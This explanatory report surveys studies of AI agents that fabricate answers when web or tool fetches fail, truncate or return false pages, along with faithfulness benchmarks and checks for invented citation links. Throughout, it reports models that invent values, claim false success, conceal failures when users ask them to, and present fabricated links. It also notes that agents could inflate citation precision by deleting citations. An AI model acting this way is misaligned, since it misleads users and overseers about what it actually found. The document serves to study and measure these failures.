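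When kaycebasques shared the *Agent Reading Test* on Hacker News, one commenter objected that most agents would fail it for the wrong reason. Their fetch tools use a cheaper model to summarise each page, and the summary would probably leave out the markers. Carey replied that this was one of the main points of the test. A missing marker therefore shows that the main model didn't receive that string, but not whether the fetch failed or the summarising model dropped it. The test also mainly measures what reaches the agent, so it is weaker evidence of whether an agent invents the text that didn't arrive.

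### Forced calls with unusable results

Sethi and colleagues tested what a model does when a tool it has called never returns a usable result. They wrote 1,024 questions, each asking for one exact value from a fictional company's records, such as an account balance or the stock level of a product. Because the accounts and products did not exist, the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not have learned the answers in training. The harness forced the model to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result each time the model tried.

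A larger Gemini model then gave each response one of the four labels described earlier. The dishonest rate is (*N*_F + *N*_U) / *N*, where *N*_F is the number of fabrications, *N*_U is the number of unfaithful refusals, and *N* is the number of trials.

The main analysis covers 688 questions. Sethi and colleagues excluded the other 336 because those questions asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so refusing on those grounds would have been truthful.

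With a short prompt telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the dishonest rate was 14.1%. Almost all of it was fabrication (13.95%). Without that instruction the rate was 10.2%. The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, with the instruction | Dishonest, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
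| Garbled characters in place of the value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | 0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout | 0% | 1.2% |

The tool signalled a failure only in the last two rows. In the other six, it reported the status "ok". The overall 14.1% is an average over equal numbers of all eight types, so it would change with a different mix. The average for the six unsignalled types is 18.8%.

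The 45.3% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts repeating an unusable value as fabrication. "The balance is [REDACTED]" falls into the same category as an invented sum of money, although few people would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a bank balance. The figures for outdated and missing information are a better guide to answers that could fool someone.

Sethi and colleagues also tried the prompts that come with three popular toolkits for building agents. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a simpler procedure, with a single turn and the full range of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the third. CrewAI's prompt was the most insistent that the model give a final answer, which may explain its high rate. None of the nine toolkits whose prompts the researchers read had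 any instruction about what to do when a tool fails. (Adding one reduced dishonesty considerably.)

These results come mostly from one model, and a judge model from the same family labelled them. A person checked 30 of the labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on questions within the tool's scope. Three other models, tested with fewer prompts, all fabricated more often when told to rely on the tool's value, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

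An agent that gets an empty result can also wrongly claim that something does not exist. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied 94 runs in which agents used real commercial data services and ended with a response containing zero rows. In 41% of them, the agent gave the user a false negative, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12%, it produced a figure from memory, such as "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". Agents tried a different search value in 11 runs, but none recovered any data.

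An agent can easily make the same mistake with a web page. If the fetch tool returns only a cookie banner and the agent tells the user that the Eastmere notice gives no reopening date, it is describing a page it hasn't read. No tool result supports the claim, even though it sounds cautious because it adds no facts.

### Visible errors and pressure to answer

Sethi's questions left the model free to report an error, but users sometimes press for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to that pressure in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. Each of their 100 tasks paired a user's request with a record of a tool call that had already failed. The failures covered unavailable web pages and records, missing attachments, crashed programs, denied permissions and stale data. The model only had to write the reply and could not try again or choose another tool.

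A fifth of the requests were neutral. The others hinted at an expected answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice between options, or asked the model to conceal the failure. Human annotators looked for two main errors. A "false success" was an unsupported claim that an action or check had succeeded, and a "fabricated detail" was specific content that required evidence the model didn't have.

With an ordinary prompt, six models produced false successes in 22.8% of responses and fabricated details in 28.3%, although the failure was plainly visible every time. Zhu and colleagues also tested two prompts designed to reduce these errors, and both helped. Most of the false successes came from forced choices and requests to conceal a failure. Among the three models tested first, the rate was 85.0% for forced choices and close to zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests. The overall rate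 for those models was 28.5%, and each of the five kinds of request made up a fifth of the tasks, so requests to conceal a failure must have produced false successes about half the time.

Results on the neutral tasks are consistent with Sethi's finding that models report visible failures honestly when nothing discourages them, so the 22.8% is not a fair estimate of how often agents hide ordinary errors. But reasonable users can also force a choice. Someone might ask, "Is Mill Lane bridge open on 12 March? Just say yes or no." A program that accepts only a date from the agent creates the same pressure without anyone intending it, because the agent has nowhere to report that the server timed out.

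Newer models did not do better. Claude Sonnet 5 had a false-success rate of 34.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra 25.0%, while the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 6.0%. One possible reason is that stronger models are better at following instructions, including ones they should resist, but the experiment can't confirm this. It also can't isolate the effect of the wording, because each kind of pressure used different tasks. Zhu and colleagues also did not report how often two annotators would have agreed.

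### Partial data

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents more freedom and more realistic tools. Their agents worked on 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. The harness made one call go wrong in one of nine ways. Some faults could clear if the agent tried again, and every task had another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs under these conditions, four models reached the correct answer 45.6% of the time, failed honestly 37.1% of the time and fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time.

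Agents fabricated by far the most often, at a rate of 38.3%, when the tool returned partial or otherwise degraded data that still looked normal. When the operating system refused permission to open a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, at 5.5%, but still fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's skill at recovering from faults does not reliably indicate how honestly it reports them.

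The 38.3% may be too low. The partial-data fault was triggered in 307 runs, but it changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the tool's normal output was a single row. But Kaynar and colleagues also counted any wrong answer stated as fact as a fabrication, and some of these were probably ordinary mistakes that had little to do with the fault.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool told them the data was unavailable. Ordinary mistakes should affect all three conditions about equally, so the 19-point gap between the first and last conditions is good evidence that the partial data itself causes fabrication. The rates in those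 two conditions were 25% and 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have got many tasks wrong whatever the tool returned.

The 16.0% is still well above the zero that Sethi and colleagues found for errors. After a denial, Kaynar's agents could still use other files and tools, which gave them more chances to find the right answer but also more material from which to construct a wrong one. A web agent is in a similar position when it can't open a page but still has search results about it.

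When a visible error never cleared, agents that retried more fabricated less often. Those that repeated the failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and honestly reported the failure in 82.2%. Retrying probably didn't make the agents honest. An agent that retries has already noticed a problem, and noticing it is likely what matters.

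Agents rarely repeated a call that returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault took effect, they repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

These outcome rates are fairly dependable because the right answers were known. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models classify what each agent had done wrong, such as looping or drifting off the task. The models agreed on only 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When they only had to decide whether an answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

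### Why truncation looks harmless in one study and harmful in another

Cut-off text was one of the least harmful failures in Sethi's study, with a dishonest rate of 3.5%, but partial data was the most harmful in Kaynar's. The two studies removed different things. Sethi's questions asked for a single value, and the text stopped before that value appeared. In Kaynar's sales example, the tool returned half the rows of a table. Each row was complete, so the agent could add them up without noticing that any were missing.

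The same difference applies to the Eastmere notice if the tool cuts it off after the two dates. An agent that needs the repair cost will not find it, but an agent asked to summarise the notice can write two sentences about when the bridge closes and reopens, and nothing in the text suggests that there was more. Most requests to summarise a page are like the second case, so Kaynar's result is probably the better guide to them. The resulting summary may contain no invented facts, but it presents part of the notice as the whole.

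An agent may invent a missing fact even when it is one the user asked for. The bug report *web_fetch returns noise-dominated, silently truncated output that drives model fabrication* describes a tool that returned 20,000 of the 66,386 characters on a GitHub project page. About 7,000 of those were settings data of no use to a reader. The result included separate fields showing that the text was incomplete, how long the full page was and where to resume. The model didn't use any of these fields, and it got two facts from the missing part of the page wrong, including the version number.

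This is a single case, but it shows why Sethi's 3.5% may be too optimistic for web pages. Nobody can guess the balance of a fictional account, but a project's name and address give plenty of hints about what the project does. The bug report also found that the same model could decline to answer when the text didn't support an answer. It attributes the difference to the noisy, truncated input. A note about truncation in a side field is evidently a much weaker signal than an error message.

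Moderate losses are common on the live web, even without a length limit. Zhang compared the text from the simple program and a browser for 3,307 pages where both had obtained the main content. The program lost more than a tenth of the sentences and figures on 17.3% of the pages, and more than half on 2.3%. The typical damaged page is therefore mostly intact, which makes the damage hard to spot.

### Do agents notice?

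Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. Six models worked through simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, in which one tool call went wrong. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number altered by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

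Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% is probably general caution rather than detection of a failure. The three kinds of error message Kraishan tested had almost identical detection rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though they called for quite different responses. The presence of an error message apparently affects detection much more than what has gone wrong.

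Written reasoning seems to help agents catch bad data. Kaynar and colleagues repeated their runs with agents that had to act without first writing out their reasoning, and fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data was partial. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 45.5%), so the extra fabrications replaced admissions of failure.

Kraishan's results appear to contradict this. Models built to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. But the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar removed written reasoning from the agents, while Kraishan's ordinary models could still write out their reasoning and were prompted to work step by step. Kraishan also judged noticing by what the agent wrote after the tool result, so a fault it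 noticed but didn't mention counted as missed. The safest reading is that an agent needs some room to reason about a result before using it, but that choosing a dedicated reasoning model won't necessarily make it notice more faults.

### From simulated tools to web pages

None of these experiments measured how often agents invent summaries of live pages that failed to load. Zhang fetched live pages but did not have agents summarise them. Sethi, Zhu and Kraishan used simulated tools, and Kaynar's web server ran on the same machine as the agent and returned fixed data. *SilentProbe* used real services, but they returned database records rather than pages. Multiplying Zhang's 20.9% by Kaynar's 38.3% would therefore not give a meaningful rate of invented summaries.

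The general pattern should still hold for real fetch failures. A model receives only the text of a tool result, so it can't distinguish a simulated timeout from a real one with the same text. Sethi, Kaynar and Kraishan used different tasks and mostly different models, and all three found that agents handle an explicit error far better than a plausible but faulty result.

The exact rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the mix of failures, the prompt and the model, and most of the models in these studies are well behind the best of late 2026. Small changes to a task can matter too. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence* withdraws an earlier claim that silent failure on a login task reflected a general weakness of browser agents, after two new tasks built to reproduce it produced no silent failures in ten runs.

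Real pages also differ from simulated results in ways that can make invented content either less or more likely. Many failed fetches return text that makes the failure obvious, such as a login form, and an agent may handle these as well as it handles an error. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark built from access barriers on real websites, treats an honest report as the correct outcome when the agent can't reach an acceptable source, or a request for help if only the user can unlock the page. Shells are more worrying because they are common, models often fail to recognise them, and they can leave the agent with only a title and a site name from which to write the rest.

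## How faithful are summaries of pages that did arrive?

An agent can still get a page wrong when the whole page reaches the model. Models do worse with documents than with the short tool results in Soni's tests. On a strict test of long answers about a supplied document, the leading model in March 2026 failed almost a quarter of the time, though most of the statements in a failed answer may well have been right.

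### Typical errors

Three of the examples below use the Eastmere notice. The other three are real answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, in which the assistant cited a source that had the facts right.

| Error | In the source | In the summary or answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered figure | The repairs will cost £86,000 | The repairs will cost £68,000 |
| Lost qualification | Mill Lane bridge will close to motor vehicles | Mill Lane bridge will close |
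| Added background | Nothing about the bridge's age | The bridge dates from 1911 |
| Wrong attribution | Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | President Zelensky called it that |
| Events out of order | Police began a new murder investigation during a convicted man's appeal | Police reopened the case after the court had cleared him |
| Merged facts | The US put tariffs on Canada and Mexico to punish them for not acting on fentanyl trafficking | The tariffs fell on goods that included "fentanyl-related items" |

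The real examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a study it ran with the BBC.

The lost qualification is easy to miss because every remaining word is on the page, but a cyclist who reads that summary might take an unnecessary detour. Changing a single word can also matter. ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience" where the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation", a difference the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered very relevant.

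Errors inside quotation marks are worse, because readers expect the exact words there. The search assistant Perplexity changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Two more quotations in the same answer appeared in none of the cited articles. ChatGPT quoted the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported this as a remark about a "stupid" trade war. The journalist who checked the answer thought the mistake probably came from that coverage.

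### Sourcing errors and accuracy errors

For the study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers given by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each assistant received the same 30 real audience questions, with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

The journalists graded accuracy and sourcing separately. An accuracy error is a wrong fact or quotation. A sourcing error is a claim that the cited source does not support, a missing source, or a reference that is wrong or impossible to check. The journalists found significant sourcing errors in 31% of answers and significant accuracy errors in 20%. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, a figure that also counts missing context and opinion presented as fact. Because 31% and 20% add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than 45%,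 at least 6% of answers must have had both significant sourcing errors and significant accuracy errors.

Gemini's results are the best evidence that sourcing errors and accuracy errors are different faults. Gemini had significant sourcing errors in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. But its accuracy was no worse than theirs, as all four had significant accuracy errors in 18 to 22% of answers. Without Gemini, the average rate of significant sourcing errors would be about 18%, so the finding that sourcing is the biggest problem depends on Gemini. A bad citation is still a fault because the reader can't use it to check the claim, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

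Quotations were somewhat more accurate than factual claims in general. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's wording or attribution. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted the least.

The accuracy figure is more useful to a reader of page summaries, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. The journalists could compare an answer with its cited source, but they couldn't see the text the assistant had received. Some errors may have come from a search excerpt or a truncated page. Others came from out-of-date sources that the assistant may have reported correctly.

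The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Between the two studies, the share of the BBC's own answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Significant accuracy errors fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not fall at all for ChatGPT and Perplexity. These comparisons are based on only 362 and 237 answers, and the first round used paid versions of some products. The assistants have all changed a great deal since then, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest, though the kinds of error are more likely to have lasted.

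### Scores for single documents

When a benchmark puts the document directly into the model's prompt, we know what text the model received. Two widely used benchmarks do this, but the error rates they measure are quite different.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a "hallucination leaderboard". The version it launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The procedure has three steps:

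1. The model receives an article and writes a summary no longer than a fifth of its length. The prompt forbids it to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and gives it a set sentence to reply with if it can't summarise the text.
2. HHEM, a detection model that Vectara also sells, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
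3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fall below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards it, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so a model can't hide a habit of refusing the hard ones.

Google's FACTS Grounding is stricter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, in which a model responds to a request about a web document of up to 32,000 tokens. The request may be for a summary, an answer to a question or a rewrite of the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check the response against the document and fail it if any claim is unsupported. They also fail responses that avoid the request, even if every claim is supported. For example, if the request was for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, they would fail a summary that says only that it is clean and renewable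 but has "some challenges too".

| Model | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination | FACTS Grounding: failed answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 38.2% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 45.3% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the length of the answers. Both benchmarks grade a whole text rather than its individual statements. If an answer contains *n* statements, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *e* independently of the others, the chance of an answer without errors is

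(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best FACTS score in December 2025, with 74.2% of its answers passing. If each answer had 20 statements and every failure was an unsupported claim, *e*, the chance that any one statement is unsupported, would be about 1.5%. A model with the same *e* would fail only about 7% of the time on summaries of five statements. These assumptions are rough, since errors tend to cluster and some FACTS failures were evasions. Still, neither failure rate is the chance that a given sentence is wrong, because both depend on how many statements the answer contains. A user who wants fewer errors might therefore ask for a shorter summary.

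Newer and more capable models did not reliably score better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, though it scored 20 points higher on another Google test, which measures how well a model answers questions with a search tool. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% on grounding, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5. On Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, while several models built to reason at length were above 10%. Vectara's prompt forbids inferences, even working out the length of the Mill Lane closure from its dates, and reasoning models may score worse because they draw more of them. If so, some of their "hallucinations" may be harmless.

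The best FACTS Grounding score had risen only slightly by March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. The best models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so their error rates could be quite different.

### How far to trust the judges

The scores are only as reliable as the models that assign them. Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, and the counts here are reconstructed from the published precision and recall. The human raters accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 115 answers, including 46 of the 68 that the human raters had rejected, and accepted the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75, including 33 of the 68, so it missed about half of the bad answers.

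The human raters accepted 79% of the answers in this sample, while the average score from the two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have been about 70%, before any deduction for evasive answers. FACTS scores may therefore be several points too low. GPT-5 agreed with the human raters 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76%, both less than the 79% a judge would have reached by accepting every answer. Such a judge could not detect bad answers, so Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad answers. The human ratings are also imperfect, since someone reading a long document can easily miss a small error.

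Vectara has acknowledged a similar weakness in automatic detectors and developed a newer method, FaithJudge, in response. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes both HHEM and FaithJudge, an LLM judge that works from a pool of human-labelled hallucinations. The leaderboard with 7,700 articles still uses a commercial version of HHEM. Large differences between models on either benchmark are probably real, but a gap of two or three points could easily come from the judge.

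### Long and difficult pages

On Vectara's leaderboard, hallucination rates generally rose with article length and were consistently higher for complex texts than for simple ones. One simple text is a first-person article about panic attacks. One complex text is a manual for an electronic device in which some pins set the boot order and others with almost the same name set the width of a data connection. A summariser could easily swap the two, and few readers would notice.

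Most web pages are short enough for both benchmarks, but a research agent may fetch papers and reports several times longer than 32,000 tokens. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests whether models invent evidence when asked about a measurement that such a document does not contain. It used 204 questions, with text placed at the beginning, middle and end of the context window (the total amount of text a model can take in at once). Higher scores mean less invented evidence. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, lower than several Chinese models.

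Some 2026 models are very good at reporting that a long document lacks a requested figure, which is encouraging for agents that look up specific facts. It is weaker evidence that their summaries are faithful, because a request for a summary doesn't name a missing item to look for, and the usual error is a distorted fact rather than an invented one.

### When a second model condenses the page

In both benchmarks, the model writing the summary has the document itself. The fetch tools in Claude Code and the Strands Agents toolkit usually give the main agent a second model's answer instead of the page, so the content is rewritten twice before it reaches the user.

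Suppose that each model introduces an error into 10% of its texts, and that the main agent repeats whatever the second model got wrong. The share of final summaries with at least one error would then be

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

Comparing the summaries with the tool results would expose only about half of these. The 19% may be too high, because the main agent might leave out the sentence containing the error.

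Omissions are probably a bigger loss than errors. The main agent has to write its question before it has seen any of the page, so the question can't cover unexpected content. If the question is when Mill Lane bridge will reopen, the summary will leave out the correction the council has put at the top of the notice. A better second model would not necessarily help. The Strands tool uses the main agent's model for the summary by default, but that second model still has only the question to indicate what the main agent needs.

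The condensed answer may also lack the page's date, author and exact wording. Without these, the main agent can't quote the page safely and has little basis for judging whether the page is reliable.

A related problem arises in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which condenses its conversation when the context window fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each condensation can drop details, such as why a fix failed. An experimental setting lets the model keep notes and search its earlier messages and tool outputs, so it can still recover details missing from the notes. A fetch tool could similarly keep the full text of each page for the model to search.

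### When the page contradicts the model's memory

A model has usually learned something about a page's subject in training, and the page may contradict it. The agent can then err by reporting what it learned in training as if it came from the page, or by accepting a false claim on the page over correct information from training.

The EBU study includes a likely case of an assistant relying on its training data instead of the page it cited. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information. Several assistants also named Francis as the current pope after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that included the date he died. Old training data is the obvious explanation for such errors, but old search results could also have caused them. *ToolFailBench* provides firmer evidence that training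 data can override retrieved content, since the models it tested ignored tool results most often in finance, where their training data was likely to contain a different figure.

Training a model to follow the page whenever it conflicts with the model's memory would correct the statement about Trump, but it would also make the model easier to fool. Training it to rely on its memory would protect it from some false pages but make it worse at reporting news, which is missing from its training data. An agent writing a summary doesn't have to decide which is right. It can report what is on the page and add separately that this conflicts with what it learned in training.

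### Faithful summaries of false pages

Agents often accept false pages without any such warning. *The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on BrowseBench, a new benchmark of 1,500 queries in science, medicine, finance and other fields. It measured how often a model that had retrieved false content included it in its answer. The rate ranged from 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 67.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 34.9% and GPT-4o at 37.9%.

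Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because the way models process text favours fluency over accuracy. They also report that adjusting one model's attention, which determines how much weight it gives each part of the text, lowered its rate of 58.7% by 12.4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the adjustment gave more weight to content that matched the search terms, not content that was true. Their three-page paper also doesn't explain how they identified false content, so the percentages are best used to compare the models.

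Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They generated four small imitations of the web, with thousands of linked articles on invented events, and recorded which statements were true. They then wrote questions with exact answers and removed any that a strong model could answer without tools. An agent could search and read articles without limit. In half of the runs, the top result of its first search was a false article written for that question and full of plausible invented statistics and study names. All of the true articles were still available.

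| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article on top | Tool calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45, then 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88, then 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83, then 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14, then 1.13 |

A single false article reduced the number of questions GPT-5 answered correctly by almost three-quarters. The agents hardly searched any more than before and remained very confident in their wrong answers. People who tried a sample of the same questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

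The human results show that the questions were answerable, but they come from only one of the four imitation webs. The test was also unusually hard on the models. Someone trying to mislead agents on the real web would seldom know the exact question in advance, and the filtering had removed every question where a model could have recognised the false claim from memory. Even with normal search, GPT-5 got a third of the answers wrong. The experiment is still good evidence that these models gave far too much weight to the first result. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may check more widely.

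Shah and Ozgur conclude that the models' main weakness is weighing the evidence they find. More searching alone would not have solved this. GPT-5 once made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

### Why a faithfulness score misses this

In one of these runs, GPT-4o confidently cited technical standards that existed only in the false article. If it copied them accurately, a judge comparing its answer with that article would have found nothing wrong. A faithfulness score depends only on the summary and the text the agent received. Suppose a hoaxer copies the Eastmere notice onto a similar-looking website and changes only the reopening date. An accurate summary of the fake will get the same score as an accurate summary of the real notice. A better judge model would not change this, because neither the summary nor the fake notice contains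 the true date.

The score can even discourage a useful warning. Suppose an agent reads the fake notice and adds, "The council's own list of roadworks gives a different date." The notice doesn't support that sentence, so a judge applying the FACTS rule to the notice alone should fail the whole answer. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the judge every page the agent fetched. The warning would then pass, but so would a summary that repeated the false date without a warning, since one of the pages supports it.

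A separate check for truth works well for facts that many independent sources report. A local notice may have no second source, and then neither the agent nor the evaluator can establish whether it is true. The most the agent can do is tell the reader who made the claim.

### What a careful summary should contain

An agent that has read the real notice could write, "According to a notice on Eastmere council's website, Mill Lane bridge will close to motor vehicles on 8 March and reopen on 19 March." Because the sentence attributes this information to the notice, it stays true even if the council has mistyped a date. Readers also know where to complain if the information is wrong.

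If the agent has found a conflicting date, it should give both dates and name the source of each. It shouldn't replace the notice's date with the other without telling the user, because a user who asked what the notice contains would then get a wrong answer. If the conflicting date comes only from the model's memory, the agent should make that clear, since that memory may be older than the page.

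Too many warnings would make summaries tiresome, and readers would soon skip the warnings. How much an agent should check depends on what the reader will do with the answer. It should check a drug dose or a legal deadline against a second source, but it doesn't need to do this for a bus diversion. The second source has to be independent, because sites that have copied the same press release count as only one source.

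"According to the page" is not enough, because it doesn't tell the reader who published the page or when. Asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have been correct when it appeared. Naming the BBC would only have made the claim more convincing, because the BBC is a reputable publisher, but adding the year would have shown readers that the information was old.

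## How is invented content detected in a finished research report?

A research agent's report can cite more than a hundred pages, and the person who asked for it usually gets only the finished text and its links. The run log, which would show what the agent fetched, normally stays with the company that runs the agent. An outsider can still follow the links, and most tests of research agents automate the checks that a careful reader would make:

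1. Does the cited address work?
2. If it doesn't, did it ever work?
3. Is the page about the same subject as the statement?
4. Does the page support the statement?

The first two checks need only a short program and a web archive. The other two take more work and leave more room for disagreement, because a person or a language model has to read the page. Most links in tested reports pass the first two checks, but far fewer pass the last one.

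### Citation recall and precision

Suppose a user asks for a report on Mill Lane bridge. The report makes ten statements, all of which need a source, and contains eight citations. A checker who follows every link finds this:

| Statement | Cited source | What the checker finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The bridge closes to motor vehicles on 8 March | Council notice | Supports it |
| 2. It reopens on 19 March | Council notice | Supports it |
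| 3. Route 14 buses will use Station Road | Bus company's page | Supports it |
| 4. The repairs will cost £86,000 | Council page on bridge repairs | Relevant, but gives no cost |
| 5. The bridge carries 4,000 vehicles a day | Council traffic survey | Address doesn't work, and no archive has a copy |
| 6. The bridge last closed in 2019 | Newspaper article | Page has gone, but an archived copy supports it |
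| 7. The bridge dates from 1911 and gained a footway in 1964 | Two local history pages | One gives 1911, the other 1964 |
| 8. Traders on Mill Lane oppose the closure | None | |
| 9. The council rejected a temporary bridge | None | |
| 10. The weight limit is 7.5 tonnes | None | |

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Here the sources support five of the ten statements (1, 2, 3, 6 and 7), so recall is 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Six of the eight citations do, counting both history pages, so precision is 75%.

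An agent can inflate its precision by removing citations. If it deleted its links for statements 4 and 5, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the report would make the same unsupported claims. Training or ranking agents on precision alone would therefore reward them for leaving doubtful statements uncited.

Most published scores measure precision, under various names. *ResearcherBench* (2025) calls it "faithfulness" and has a separate "groundedness" score for how much of a report has citations at all.

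### Dead links and invented links

When a link leads nowhere, either the agent invented the address or a real page has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their program did the following for each link:

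1. It requested the address. An error code or a failed connection counted as a broken link, except for code 403, which many sites use to turn away automated visitors.
2. It looked up each broken link in the archive.
3. If the archive had a copy from any date, it classed the link as stale, meaning that the page once existed. If there was no copy, it classed the link as hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues applied this to answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given to the 100 research questions in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The answers contained 23,269 links, and Rao and colleagues judged 3 to 13% of each system's links to be invented. (The larger total of 53,090 in the study's abstract apparently includes systems they left out of the analysis.)

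| System | Links | Broken | Judged invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

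Two of the ten systems were research agents and eight were models with a search tool. The research agents invented 10.7% of their pooled links, and the search models invented 4.8% of theirs. But Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the research agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The data therefore show that Gemini's agent invented many addresses, but they don't show that research agents in general do.

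Research agents' reports contain more invented links per report because they cite so much. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained around 15 that the method classified as invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links, of which one or two were classified as invented. GPT-4.1 gave three or four links per answer, so most of its answers would have had none.

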